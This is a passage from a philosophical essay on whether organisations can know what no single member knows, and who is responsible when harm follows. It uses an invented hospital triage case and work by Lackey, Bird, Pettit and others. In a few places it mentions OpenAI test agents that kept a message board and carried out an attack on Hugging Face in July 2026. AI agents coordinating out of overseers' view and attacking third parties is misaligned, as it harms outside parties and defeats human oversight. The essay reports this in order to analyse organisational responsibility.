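A common chart would be harder to make. Staff could keep one record of every unusual observation about a system, and that alone would have helped at OpenAI. But a navigation chart works because everybody agrees on what a position is and how to mark it. Developers have no comparable agreed way to describe everything an AI agent can do. Two teams might record the same behaviour in different words, and a full record might be too long for anyone to read.

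The overlapping skills of the Palau's crew take years to develop. An AI developer could build similar overlap by moving people between training, testing and security, and requiring managers to spend time in each. This would cost money and slow the work, and skills learned on one generation of models may be out of date by the next. It may also become less practical as AI systems take over junior work, since future senior staff may never have done that work themselves.

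The crew also worked under one command in one harbour, and everyone aboard wanted to keep the ship from running aground. Companies in an AI supply chain have different customers and secrets, and the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed often saw harm as someone else's concern. Contracts and laws can require companies to share information, but they can't easily create the close working relationships of a crew.

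Navigators also draw on centuries of work on how charts, compasses and bearings behave, and engineers can explain the speeds on a pilot's card. No reorganisation can give an AI developer the equivalent, because nobody can yet explain in comparable detail why a large AI model behaves as it does. When that explanation is part of what must be understood, the developer lacks even distributed understanding. Its staff can watch the model closely and share everything they learn, but sharing won't produce an explanation that depends on facts none of them has.

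## Does a group know what none of its members knows?

Knowing a fact takes less than understanding it, as the ward manager's one-line warning showed. So a hospital might conceivably know a fact that none of its staff knows, even if it can't understand anything in its own right.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey explains in The Philosophers' Magazine why this matters for responsibility. A company that calls its product safe is lying only if it believes the product is unsafe. And to hold an organisation fully responsible for a harm, we may have to show that it "knew, or at least should have known" certain facts. Nobody at the invented hospital knew that seriously ill patients were waiting overnight. If the hospital itself still knew, it left them waiting knowingly; otherwise, we can say at most that it should have known.

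### Knowing through other people

Scientists constantly rely on results they haven't checked. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed the pictures, measuring 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of the article's authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

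Hardwig reduces this kind of work to a chain of five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that if n and o are both true, so is p.
- E knows that D knows p.

D draws the final conclusion, but has no evidence for n or o beyond good reasons to trust B and C. E hasn't even followed D's reasoning. If nobody knows p, then much of science isn't knowledge, which Hardwig finds hard to accept. He sees two alternatives. Either D and E know p without the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or no individual knows p and only the community of five does. In the second case, D should say "we know", not "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers, but suggests that they may find it easier to say that the community knows p, since they can then keep believing that a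 knower must understand what it knows and have evidence for it.

The hospital's reporting rules create a similar chain that ends with the ward manager. Either she knows that the scores are unreliable even though she doesn't have the evidence, or she, the developer and the IT staff know it together.

Before anyone talks, though, nobody at the hospital is in D's position, because nobody knows what the others know. Hardwig's argument gives us a reason to credit a community with knowledge once its members have passed their conclusions along, but it doesn't show that the hospital in the original example knew about the danger.

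### Beliefs that members hold, and beliefs they stand by

On the simplest summative account of belief, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, quote the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that to call the industrial working class determined is just to say that all or most industrial workers are. We can treat knowledge the same way and say that a group knows whatever most of its members know or, more generously, whatever some of them know.

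Margaret Gilbert proposed a non-summative account of group belief in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). In the later version of her account, a group believes that p exactly when its members have jointly committed to believing p as a body. They make the commitment by openly showing that they are ready to make it together, and none of them can cancel it alone. When they speak or act as members of the group, they must behave as a single believer in p would. If one of them denies p, the others have standing to object, though a member can still say "Personally, I doubt it".

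Suppose Joe tells Karen it's a lovely day, and she politely agrees. They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Gilbert and Pilchman think she has described the pair's belief correctly, whatever she and Joe privately think.

Carter gives an example in *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat* of a group that seems to know something none of its members knows. Three experts in dating pottery examine a pot, follow the strictest scientific standards, and conclude together that it dates from about 14,000 BC. All three are creationists who privately believe that the Earth is less than 6,000 years old. If group knowledge requires only a joint commitment to a well-founded truth, the group knows the pot's age even though no member does.

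Critics object that knowledge requires belief, and that a joint commitment produces only acceptance, a policy of reasoning as if something were true. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that philosophers worked out the difference between belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, and shouldn't assume it applies to groups.

Lackey's objection seems more serious. She imagines that everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the evidence that smoking causes cancer and privately thinks the company should print warnings, but for financial and legal reasons, none of them would accept this as the company's view. If a company has only the evidence its members jointly accept, Philip Morris has no reason to print warnings, and might even be justified in believing that smoking is harmless. Lackey calls that absurd, since members can't change what evidence a group has by agreeing to ignore it.

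She doesn't think we can just count members' beliefs either. Suppose 99 prison guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them have good reason to think it is Alan alone, a third Bart alone, and a third Chris alone. All 99 believe that someone is planning an escape, but for each prisoner, 66 guards believe he isn't. If the group believes whatever most of its members believe, it believes that one of the three is planning an escape, and also that Alan isn't, Bart isn't and Chris isn't.

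Lackey's own account ties a group's justified belief to its members without simply adding up their opinions. Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, sets out its two conditions. A group justifiedly believes that p if and only if:

1. A significant percentage of its operative members justifiedly believe that p, and the grounds for their beliefs fit together coherently.
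2. If the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, by the standards that apply to them as individuals and as a group, the evidence as a whole would still make p sufficiently probable.

Operative members are those responsible for what the group believes, such as a company's board of directors. A "significant percentage" could be all of them, or one person if a dictator runs the group. The guards fail the first condition because their grounds contradict one another. Philip Morris can't exclude the evidence by refusing to accept it, because the second condition covers everything its members know.

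### Can a group know what is only in its files?

Alexander Bird goes further than Gilbert. He thinks a group can know something that no living member has even heard of. In his example, Dr N. publishes a discovery in a reputable, peer-reviewed journal. Years later, everyone who read the article has died or forgotten it. Bird holds that the scientific community still knows what Dr N. discovered, because any scientist who needs the result can look it up. By contrast, if Dr Q. makes a discovery and dies without publishing it, the community never knew it.

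Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* gives Bird's three conditions for a group to be capable of knowledge. The group must characteristically produce statements, such as journal articles, and have a mechanism, such as peer review, whose function is to make those statements more likely to be true. The statements must also influence what the group does or thinks next. In Lackey's reconstruction, which Povich accepts, such a group knows that p when p is true and the information is accessible to the members who need it.

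Lackey objects that having access to a fact isn't the same as knowing it. If a letter on your desk contains a friend's confession to a crime, you are in a position to know about the crime, but you don't know about it until you read the letter. She sees no reason to treat an unread journal article differently.

Lackey (2014), in *Socially extended knowledge*, also argues that Bird's view conflicts with two principles:

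- **Knowledge and action:** anyone who knows that p, whether a person or a group, is epistemically rational to act as if p. Roughly, they have good enough grounds to rely on p when deciding what to do.
- **Groups and members:** a group does something only if at least one of its members does something that helps to cause it.

If the scientific community knew Dr N.'s result, it would be rational for the community to approve a drug whose safety depends on that result. But the community can approve a drug only through its members, and none of them has heard of the result. If they approved the drug, they would be right only by luck. Approving it would not be rational, so the community doesn't know the result.

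By the same reasoning, if the hospital knew of the danger, it would be rational for it to have doctors see low-scoring patients at once. But only the ward staff could arrange that, and as far as they can tell, they would be taking doctors away from sicker people.

Povich replies that acting *on* knowledge is different from merely acting *in accordance with* it. A woman who knows that a drug is safe but approves it because of a coin toss acts in accordance with her knowledge, but not on it. Her approval is irrational, but she still knows that the drug is safe. Likewise, the scientists' approval is irrational because Dr N.'s article played no part in it, but that doesn't show that the community lacked the knowledge.

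Povich imagines two reliable computer systems to show how an article could play a part in a decision without anybody having read it. One searches old publications for sound results and finds Dr N.'s. The other uses the result to recommend a drug, and a scientist clicks "approve". This seems to answer Lackey's argument if that argument is taken as a general refutation. But the reply requires some route from the stored fact to the decision, which the original hospital lacks.

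Carter discusses a further objection from Lackey. Suppose scientists who have never seen Dr N.'s article come to believe the opposite and say so at conferences. If their mistake destroys the community's knowledge, a group can lose knowledge because of what its members believe, even though it didn't need any member's belief to have that knowledge. This looks arbitrary. If their mistake doesn't destroy the knowledge, the community knows something that it also believes to be false. The ward manager's belief that low-scoring patients can safely wait creates the same difficulty for anyone who thinks the hospital knew.

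Povich suggests that Dr N.'s result might instead undermine the false belief, since the community had a reliable way of finding the result in its own journals. That is plausible, but it seems to show only that the community wasn't entitled to its false belief, not that it knew the truth.

### A structure that works

One of Lackey's examples closely resembles the hospital case. A Chicago police officer knows that a boy called Jimmy Smith is missing. Another, who lives next door to the family, knows that Jimmy was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt that morning. A third has seen a child in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man near a park. None of them knows what the others know. Lackey takes Bird's view to imply that the department knows that the child was probably Jimmy, and she thinks this can't be right.

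Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, defend the general idea behind Bird's view but agree with her about this case. They think a group knows something only if it has a properly working structure designed to deal with that kind of information. The department exists partly to find missing children, which requires combining reports quickly. It has no way to do that, so it doesn't know where Jimmy is, even if someone could easily have asked the three officers.

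Now suppose that every officer must send reports to a central computer. When the reports together indicate where a missing child, Jimmy, probably is, a light comes on and the computer prints the conclusion. Hiller and Randall say that the department then knows where Jimmy probably is, even if no officer has read the print-out, and that it is accountable if it fails to act. If the computer breaks down without anyone noticing, the department doesn't know, although the officers have the same thoughts in both cases. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* takes a position between Lackey's and Bird's, that a group can have knowledge of its own but only because of features of its individual members. On that view, it is hard to see how a broken computer alone could change whether the department knows.

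Hiller and Randall also explain why an old journal article might count as knowledge when an old police file doesn't. Scientists publish and index their results so that others can find them years later. If police officers rarely search their archive, the department doesn't know about a clue buried there. Not every member needs access to what the group knows. In another example, 1,000 people each memorise a different 1,000 digits of pi and keep a list of their names in order. Together they know the first million digits, which no one could hold in memory. If somebody destroys the list, the group no longer knows them. Hiller and Randall also cite the USS Palau, though its plotter could presumably read the ship's position off the chart.

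Hiller and Randall answer Lackey's argument about rational action by qualifying her principle. They say that a group that knows something is rational to act on it only in the right setting, which depends on how the group works. Lackey describes a United Nations commission whose computer combines 47 members' data, finds that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising, and sends the finding to a newspaper before any member sees it. If the members had to vote on funding for Latino programmes, the finding would not affect their votes. Hiller and Randall reply that a snap vote is the wrong setting. The commission could have decided in advance to vote for more funding if the birth rate rose, and left an intern to press the button.

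Their qualification could make the principle too easy to satisfy, because a defender could always blame the setting when a group fails to act. This is less of a problem when we can say beforehand what the group would do with the information. We can do that for the police, who have the light and the print-out, but not for the hospital, which has nothing similar.

Koscholke offers a counterexample to Lackey's account that doesn't need a computer. Mrs Smith, who owns a lemonade company, protects her secret recipe with a password and divides the password among her employees. In a version with three employees, she might tell one that the first character is 7, another that if the first is 7, the second is K, and the last that if the second is K, the third is 4. None of them believes that the third character is 4, because none has enough information to work it out. But it seems natural to say that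 the employees as a group know the password. If so, a group can know something, and justifiedly believe it, without any member believing it.

Koscholke compares the group with one person who knows the whole password. If the group and the person sat in separate closed rooms and answered written questions, we couldn't tell from outside which room held the group. The hospital would probably fail this test. If somebody asked "Can low-scoring patients safely wait tonight?", the question would go to the ward manager, and she would say yes. Mrs Smith has also arranged the information so that her employees can combine it when they need the recipe, but nobody has done this at the hospital.

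Koscholke's answer to the unopened letter is less convincing. He argues that we can know things we have never accessed. Someone who knows that today is Thursday also knows that either today is Thursday or some other claim is true, even if they have never thought about the other claim. But that follows trivially from a fact they already know, while the letter contains new information. He acknowledges that his arguments aren't conclusive.

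### Did the hospital know?

Suppose that the hospital employs all three people, and that it also has an incident database. In one version of the case, each of them files a report of the fact that they know, and nobody reads the reports. In another, software compares the reports and issues a warning that seriously ill patients are waiting at night, but nobody reads the warning. The accounts give these answers to the question of whether the hospital knew of the danger:

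| Account | No database | Three unread reports | One unread warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | No | No | No |
| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | No | No | No, unless staff had agreed to stand by the software's warnings |
| Accessible information (Bird, as Lackey reads him) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working structure | No | No | Yes, if staff normally act on warnings |
| Members' justified beliefs (Lackey) | No | No | No |

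The exception for joint commitment comes from Gilbert's point that members can agree in advance to believe, as a body, whatever their leader says in a certain setting. They may then be committed to a belief they haven't heard about yet. Staff could perhaps give software the leader's role, although Gilbert's example is a person.

The row of yeses assumes that the hospital checks its information well enough to meet Bird's other conditions. It also relies on a reading that he doesn't consistently support. Hiller and Randall point out that later in the same article he says what matters is whether information can play a role in the group's decisions because of how the group works. On that reading, his answers would be much closer to theirs.

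For them, the last column depends on the staff's habits. If staff normally read the warnings and missed this one, the hospital is like the police department whose light has come on. If they never read the warnings, the structure isn't working and the hospital didn't know. Awkwardly, a hospital that ignores every warning then knows less than one that overlooks a single warning, though the first surely behaves worse.

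On Lackey's account, the hospital didn't know about the danger, but it wasn't justified in believing that its patients were safe either. If the ward manager is the relevant operative member and has reasonable grounds for thinking that low-scoring patients can wait, that belief meets the first condition. It fails the second, because full disclosure would bring out the facts that make it false.

The answers change if the developer works for an outside company. The hospital then lacks one of the three facts, and only the hospital and its supplier together have all three. The two may not form a group that can know anything. According to *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, Bird's main example of a group that can know things is the community of semiconductor physicists, which he considers sufficiently integrated. The article suggests that some specialist communities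 within philosophy don't yet appear to meet that standard. A hospital and its software supplier may not meet it either.

### Knowing and failing to find out

Leaving patients to wait when you know they are seriously ill is usually worse than failing to discover that they are. The two accusations also need different evidence. An accuser could show that the hospital knew by pointing to a manager with the relevant authority who knew, or perhaps to a working system that had recorded the danger. The hospital couldn't then excuse itself by saying that the staff on duty were unaware. Whether a court may combine what different employees know is a separate legal question.

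To prove that the hospital should have known, the accuser has to show that it had reason to look and that a reasonable search would have found the danger. This puts the fault earlier, when the hospital began using the score at night without a way to combine what its staff knew. Hiller and Randall make the same point about the police, whose methods an auditor could examine and correct. The hospital might answer that no sensible check would have brought these three facts together. That defence looks weak because two telephone calls would have been enough, though it would be stronger if the facts had been hidden among thousands of others.

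Even if a group knows something through a working system, this doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a human who understands or is in a position to understand. No officer gains any understanding from the police computer's print-out until somebody reads it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises both kinds of accusation. Some people at OpenAI had known about the agents' message board since May. If a company knows whatever some of its staff know, OpenAI knew about the board when it restarted the tests in July. On Lackey's account, whether OpenAI knew depends on whether those people, whom it hasn't identified, were operative members for decisions about the tests. If accessible records were enough for knowledge, OpenAI might also have known for days that its agents were responsible for the attack before anyone there realised. It makes more sense to say that OpenAI should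 have been watching the tests closely enough to find out.

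## If only the group understood, who is responsible?

Suppose a man dies after waiting all night at the invented hospital, and his family asks who is responsible. They might blame the hospital, blame the people who each knew one of the three facts, or conclude that nobody was at fault. Philosophers have defended all of these answers.

### Can the hospital itself be to blame?

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a case discussed by the philosopher Philip Pettit. On 6 March 1987, a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. An official inquiry found the company's checks and management extremely sloppy, but the courts couldn't identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault to deserve a fitting penalty. Pettit thinks this leaves a shortfall in responsibility, which we can make up by holding the company itself responsible.

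In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit say when a group is fit to be held responsible for a choice:

- The choice matters morally, because the group could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- The group has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge its options.
- The group has the control that it needs to choose between them.

The group must also be an agent, meaning that it forms judgements and goals and acts on them fairly coherently. People waiting at a bus stop don't do this, but a committee with a voting rule can. Its judgements may differ from its members', as another of Pettit's examples shows. A three-member committee at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. It will do so if and only if a majority agrees with each of three claims: the danger is serious, the measure would work, and staff can bear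 the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three points has a two-to-one majority, so the committee imposes the pay cut even though every member opposes it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the committee voted directly on the pay cut, it would reject the measure while officially accepting every reason for it. List and Pettit conclude that, for its decisions to fit its reasons, a group must sometimes adopt a view most of its members reject.

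Employees who resent the cut will find three people who can each truthfully say they opposed it. That doesn't fully excuse the members, since they accepted the voting rule and let the result stand. The example also differs from the hospital case because it involves disagreement rather than ignorance. Each committee member considered all three points, but nobody at the hospital considered the three facts together, so there was no group judgement about them.

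The hospital can still meet List and Pettit's conditions. It controlled whether to rank patients by the score at night, and that choice had obvious moral stakes. It also had the means to judge the choice, since it employed people who could have asked the right questions and called the developer. So even if the hospital didn't know about the danger, the family can blame it for using the score without finding out.

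Neil Levy's *Socializing Responsibility* (2018) defends the responsibility of groups in a different way. It starts from Fischer's account of responsibility, which also lies behind the tracing condition. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it lets them recognise a sufficient range of reasons to act differently, and would lead them to respond to at least one of those reasons. Levy argues that several people can have this ability together when none of them has it alone. He adapts a thought experiment in which neuroscientists control the brain of a man called Plum and make him commit a murder. Each scientist might respond to so little information that none of them understands what they are helping to cause. If their responses still amount to an intelligent reaction to reasons, Levy thinks the whole arrangement is an agent we could blame.

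The hospital staff also each had only part of the information, but together they didn't respond intelligently to the missing value. The hospital might still qualify, since it would respond to plenty of other reasons, such as a patient collapsing in the waiting area, and Fischer doesn't require an agent to notice every good reason.

Levy's other argument seems more useful here. People often have to rely on cues from institutions to judge what to trust, so they can reason well and still form a false belief. If the hospital told its staff that experts had tested the score, the ward manager had good reason to rely on it. The hospital is then responsible for her ignorance as well as the delay.

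But Levy also co-wrote *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (Giubilini and Levy, 2018), which argues that most of what people call collective responsibility reduces to individual responsibility, and that the genuinely collective kind applies only to individuals engaged in joint action, not to organised groups. If that is right, "the hospital is to blame" is mostly shorthand for blaming particular managers.

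### What blaming an organisation leaves undone

Isaac Taylor argued in 2024 that collective responsibility will fill few of the gaps in responsibility that AI creates. In his view, the available models of it either don't apply to the use of AI or don't solve the problems that come with a lack of responsibility.

Suppose one company built the triage score and another runs the data feed. Each company may be a group agent, and so may the hospital. But the three organisations together have no board and no shared procedure for weighing evidence or making decisions, so they don't form a group agent that could be responsible for the combined system. AI projects are often divided in this way. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces responsibility gaps to this kind of fragmentation among developers, buyers, regulators and users, rather than to anything puzzling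 about machines.

Even when one organisation is clearly to blame, the family may not get what they want. Da Silva mentions compensation, apologies and explanations among the things people can lose when nobody is responsible. A hospital can pay compensation, but the money may come out of other patients' care. Levy accepts that it is hard to hold a group to account without harming members who don't deserve it, and suggests that we can sometimes dissolve the group instead. That might be reasonable for a fraudulent company, but closing the only hospital in a town would harm the people who depend on it.

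In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List tentatively argues that AI systems could be responsible under certain conditions, as corporations can. A triage score is far from meeting those conditions, because it can't judge whether hospitals ought to use it at night, and it can't refuse to be used. A more capable system might be able to do both, but it is hard to see how blaming it would help the family.

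### Somebody decided to use it

Wood (2024) replied to Taylor that discussions like this must take account of how wars and armed forces actually work. He argues that however autonomous a weapon is, one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy it and for everything that follows. Wood (2025) adds that commanders can set limits on a weapon's operation and targets before they release it. He thinks this can keep responsibility clear even if nobody supervises the weapon while it selects and attacks targets.

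A paper from the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) applies the same idea to weapons that behave unpredictably. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon might kill large numbers of people in ways they couldn't predict, they are morally responsible when it does so unjustly. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

The title of Taylor's reply to Wood, *Responsibility for What?* (2024), is a good question to ask about the hospital. Suppose the director of emergency care decided to use the score at night. She is plainly responsible for that decision. If she never asked what happens when data are missing, she is probably also to blame for the man's death. But if she did ask, and the developer assured her that the score could handle missing data, she made a reasonable decision based on false information, and it seems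 too harsh to blame her for everything that followed.

Wood is right that we can nearly always find someone who made the decision, but that person doesn't automatically meet the epistemic condition for responsibility for the harm. A director who buys a medical product with good test results may have no idea that she is gambling, whereas a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon knows that he is.

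### Does everyone's share add up to the whole?

We could instead hold each person responsible for a part of what went wrong. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, asks how far this works for groups whose members constantly exchange information, such as research teams. He argues that a well-functioning team monitors itself. If an experimenter delivers poor data, for example, the mathematician notices and warns the physicist. Palermos thinks the team forms its beliefs responsibly as long as its members keep interacting this way and none raises a doubt, even if no member fully understands how the whole process works.

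Palermos suggests that if investigators can trace a mistake to one member, such as a false belief that spread through the team, we can hold that member responsible for it. But however many individual failings they find, some responsibility always belongs to the team, because its reliability comes partly from how its members interact and so can't be divided up among them.

Palermos then doubts whether members of such a team can be even partly responsible for its beliefs, since their contributions are so entangled. But he suggests that by working together, the members commit themselves to things like checking data or speaking up. Someone who breaks that commitment can be responsible for breaking it, perhaps morally and even legally, whether or not they are partly responsible for the team's beliefs.

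In the hospital case, people barely interacted, so their contributions are easier to separate. But for the same reason, under Palermos's theory they don't form a team that could take on the remaining responsibility. They also hadn't made commitments to one another. The developer never promised to tell the ward about missing values, and the IT staff never promised to tell the developer what the feed omits. If they did something wrong, it must be because they had a duty to work together whether or not they had agreed to.

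### A duty to join forces

Frank Hindriks has proposed a duty of this kind. Fleisher and Šešelja explain it with an example in *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*. The wind starts to sweep twelve children out to sea. Three parents are on the beach, and each has time to save only one child by swimming. But any two adults can operate a boat that could save all twelve.

It seems obvious that the parents ought to save all the children, but it is hard to say who has that duty, because no parent can do it alone and three strangers on a beach aren't a group agent. Hindriks solves this by dividing the duty into two stages. At first, each parent has a duty to mobilise the others by pointing out the boat and persuading them to help, and to listen if someone else tries to do the same. They have a duty as a group to rescue the children only once enough of them are ready to act. If nobody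 speaks, the group never acquires that duty, and we can blame the parents only for failing to mobilise one another.

Fleisher and Šešelja extend the idea to harms to knowledge. In the early twentieth century, medical researchers largely gave up the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, although the evidence suggested it was still worth pursuing. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause. Sustaining a line of research takes many people, so Fleisher and Šešelja would look for a duty on scientists to mobilise one another.

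All the parents at the beach can see that the children are in danger, whereas nobody at the hospital can see that the patients are. The epistemic condition that Fleisher and Šešelja use allows for this, because it requires only that a person have, or be able to form, a justified belief that a harm is coming and that a joint effort might prevent it. The staff could form that belief only by talking to each other, so their duty has to begin with sharing what they know.

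This suggests a duty to pass on, ask for and combine knowledge:

- People should pass on what they know if they have reason to think that others may be relying on it without knowing it.
- They should ask about facts that their own work depends on and that others are better placed to know.
- When the facts come together, the people involved should work out what follows and make sure that someone acts on it.

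The "reason to think" limit is essential because nobody can pass on everything they know. How much reason a person needs presumably depends on how bad the harm could be and how much trouble it would be to send a message.

### Who should have spoken at the hospital?

The developer knew that a missing laboratory value makes very ill patients look well, and he had a strong duty to pass this on. He could expect the value to be missing somewhere, even if he had never heard of this hospital's night feed. He should have told every customer and asked whether their data always included the value. A sentence deep in a manual would technically have passed on the fact, but it would have done little to get anyone to act.

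The IT staff's main duty was to ask. They knew that the night feed was incomplete and that the score depended on it, but not whether the missing value mattered. One email to the developer would have settled the question. Their excuse is stronger if the feed serves forty systems and omits a hundred values, since they would then have had little reason to single out this one. They could still have asked each supplier which values its system needs.

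The ward manager seems to have had the weakest duty. Any error in the score would affect patients through her decisions, so she had reason to ask when a low score might be wrong. But if the hospital had told her to rely on the score, she had less reason to suspect a problem. Her main duties were to listen to warnings and to report any low-scoring patient who turned out to be seriously ill. If she had seen this happen on three nights and told nobody, she would be much more to blame.

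The director of emergency care knew none of the three facts, yet she may have had the strongest duty to combine them. That duty came from her role and from knowing who knew what. She knew that the score depended on software, a data feed and the ward's routine, and that different people understood each of them. As director, she could have called a meeting before the score went into use, whereas nobody is in charge on the beach.

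The duty is easier to apply at OpenAI because people had already seen something odd. The team that noticed the agents' message board in May had reason to tell whoever ran later tests, and the leaders who handled the July outage had reason to ask about earlier alarms before the tests resumed. Until the company says who told whom, outsiders can't judge which of them failed.

A duty to join forces also has an advantage over group agency, because it can apply across organisations. The parents on the beach had no shared procedure for making decisions. A hospital and its suppliers don't have one either, but their staff can still have duties to talk to one another.

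But even if everyone involved failed in their duty, these were small failures compared with a man's death. The IT staff didn't send an email, and the director didn't hold a meeting. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we strongly feel someone should bear and how much our theories let us assign. On that definition, a gap can exist even when several people are partly to blame.

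Each person also has the excuse that speaking up might not have helped, because someone else could have ignored them. The IT staff's email would have helped only if the developer had answered it, and the developer's answer would have helped only if someone had told the ward.

### Could it be nobody's fault?

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that nobody is responsible for. According to Da Silva, they distinguish causal, epistemic and normative voids, depending on which condition for responsibility people fail to meet. The hospital case looks like an epistemic void, since several people helped cause the delay and could have acted differently, but none of them knew about the danger.

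Other researchers have studied voids mathematically, using a strict definition of responsibility. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have guaranteed it wouldn't happen, whatever anyone else did. A procedure has a gap if it can lead to an outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense, and diffusion if it can lead to one for which two or more people are responsible.

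*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates both problems with a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. Competition rules require a woman and a man from the team to appear in the same colour, so the judges disqualify the team unless Ann's costume matches Bob's or Charles's.

| Who chooses when | Who could have guaranteed a match | Problem |
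|---|---|---|
| All at the same time | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, then Bob, then Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, then Charles, then Ann | Ann | Neither |

When they all choose at once, nobody knows what colour to match. If Ann goes first, either man can copy her, so both men are responsible if neither does. If she goes last, only she can guarantee a match. But taking turns doesn't always make someone responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. Neither can guarantee that the prisoner will live, whichever goes first. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, nobody is responsible under the strict definition.

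Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, proved that if everyone knows what has happened so far, the yes-or-no procedures with no responsibility gap are exactly the "elected dictatorships", in which every possible course of events includes a point where one person can secure either result. For example, a dean can make a decision herself or leave it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, so none is ever responsible. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because she could have decided otherwise. The hospital's director would be in the same position if she let a committee decide whether to use the score.

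Naumov and Tao (2025) showed in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that if people take turns and can see all earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion of responsibility is an elected dictatorship. With only two people, one of them must have complete power from the start. Someone always had the power to secure a different result, so these procedures have no responsibility gaps either.

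But responsibility can still be diffused in an elected dictatorship. Under the US Constitution, Congress can override the president's veto of a bill. If it fails to do so, Congress and the president are both responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law.

These results are about power, so a dictator in this sense might not understand anything. To allow for ignorance, Naumov and Tao consider a game in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. Bob could pick the long straw, but he doesn't know which it is, so it would be unfair to blame him for picking the short one. To be responsible, a person must therefore also know how to prevent the outcome. When people have incomplete information, the procedures without gaps fall between two versions of elected dictatorship, which Naumov and Tao call epistemic and semi-epistemic.

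The ward manager was in Bob's position. There weren't enough doctors to see everyone at once, and she didn't know which low-scoring patients were seriously ill. Naumov and Tao think people can still be responsible if they know from the start that they will find out in time what to do. That might have applied to the ward manager if she had known she could learn from two telephone calls which scores to distrust, but she didn't know there was anything to find out.

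This mathematics seems to give some support to requiring that one person understand the system, because a procedure with no responsibility gaps needs someone with decisive power and perhaps some knowledge of how to use it. But that person needs to know only how to prevent the bad outcome, not how the whole system works.

The strict definition is also too lenient. Under it, a developer who deliberately says nothing about the fault is not responsible, because a warning from him wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone acted. The duty to join forces is a better way to judge him, since he could at least have tried to mobilise the others. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another sense of responsibility, in which the clemency board and the governor are both responsible because each did something that ensured the execution.

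The definition comes from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. These researchers take the principle from a 1969 article by Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to reject it. He imagined someone who does wrong for his own reasons, without realising that another person would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The man couldn't have avoided doing it, but he still seems blameworthy. The board and the governor are in a similar position, because each refuses freely even though the other's refusal would have been enough.

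### Is the gap new with AI?

Llorca Albareda thinks we have to choose between two ways of understanding responsibility gaps in AI. If we look for responsible individuals, the gap becomes the problem of many hands. If we stop looking for them, we have to accept that groups can be responsible, and the gap becomes a problem of group agency. Which problem we face depends on what kind of agency we think AI has.

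This fits the hospital well, but it is less clear whether it fits a system that fails in a way no one involved could have discovered by sharing what they knew. Da Silva quotes Andreas Matthias's example of a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in images of cells. Its makers take great care to avoid missed cancers, but much less care to avoid false alarms. Suppose it wrongly diagnoses a healthy person with cancer because of something it learned that nobody knew about. Adding up what individuals knew doesn't explain who is responsible, and neither does treating them as a group.

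Llorca Albareda could answer that people still chose to use the system while knowing that it might make mistakes they couldn't predict. We would then have to ask whether they were right to take that risk, which is an old question about individuals and organisations. I'd expect—

with some hesitation—that answer to hold for most AI products now on sale, since their makers and buyers know that they sometimes fail in unexpected ways.

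People who knowingly take such a risk can also decide beforehand who will answer for it. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, proposes assigning responsibilities across everyone involved based on what is effective and fair rather than who is directly to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* suggests that people who use medical AI they can't fully understand should take on and share responsibility for the outcome.

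The hospital and its suppliers could do this by contract, even though they don't form a group agent. The developer's company might answer for warning customers about missing values, the hospital's IT department for checking the feed, and the director for the decision to use the score at night. Accepting this role wouldn't make the director blameworthy for a danger she couldn't reasonably have discovered. But she would owe the family an explanation and have a strong reason to question the company and the IT department before the first patient had to wait.

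## Can an organisation avoid responsibility by keeping knowledge apart?

If a hospital director has to answer only for the dangers she knew about in a triage score, she has a good reason not to look for others, and she can also arrange the work so that nobody else finds them. Making her answer for every danger gives her a good reason to look.

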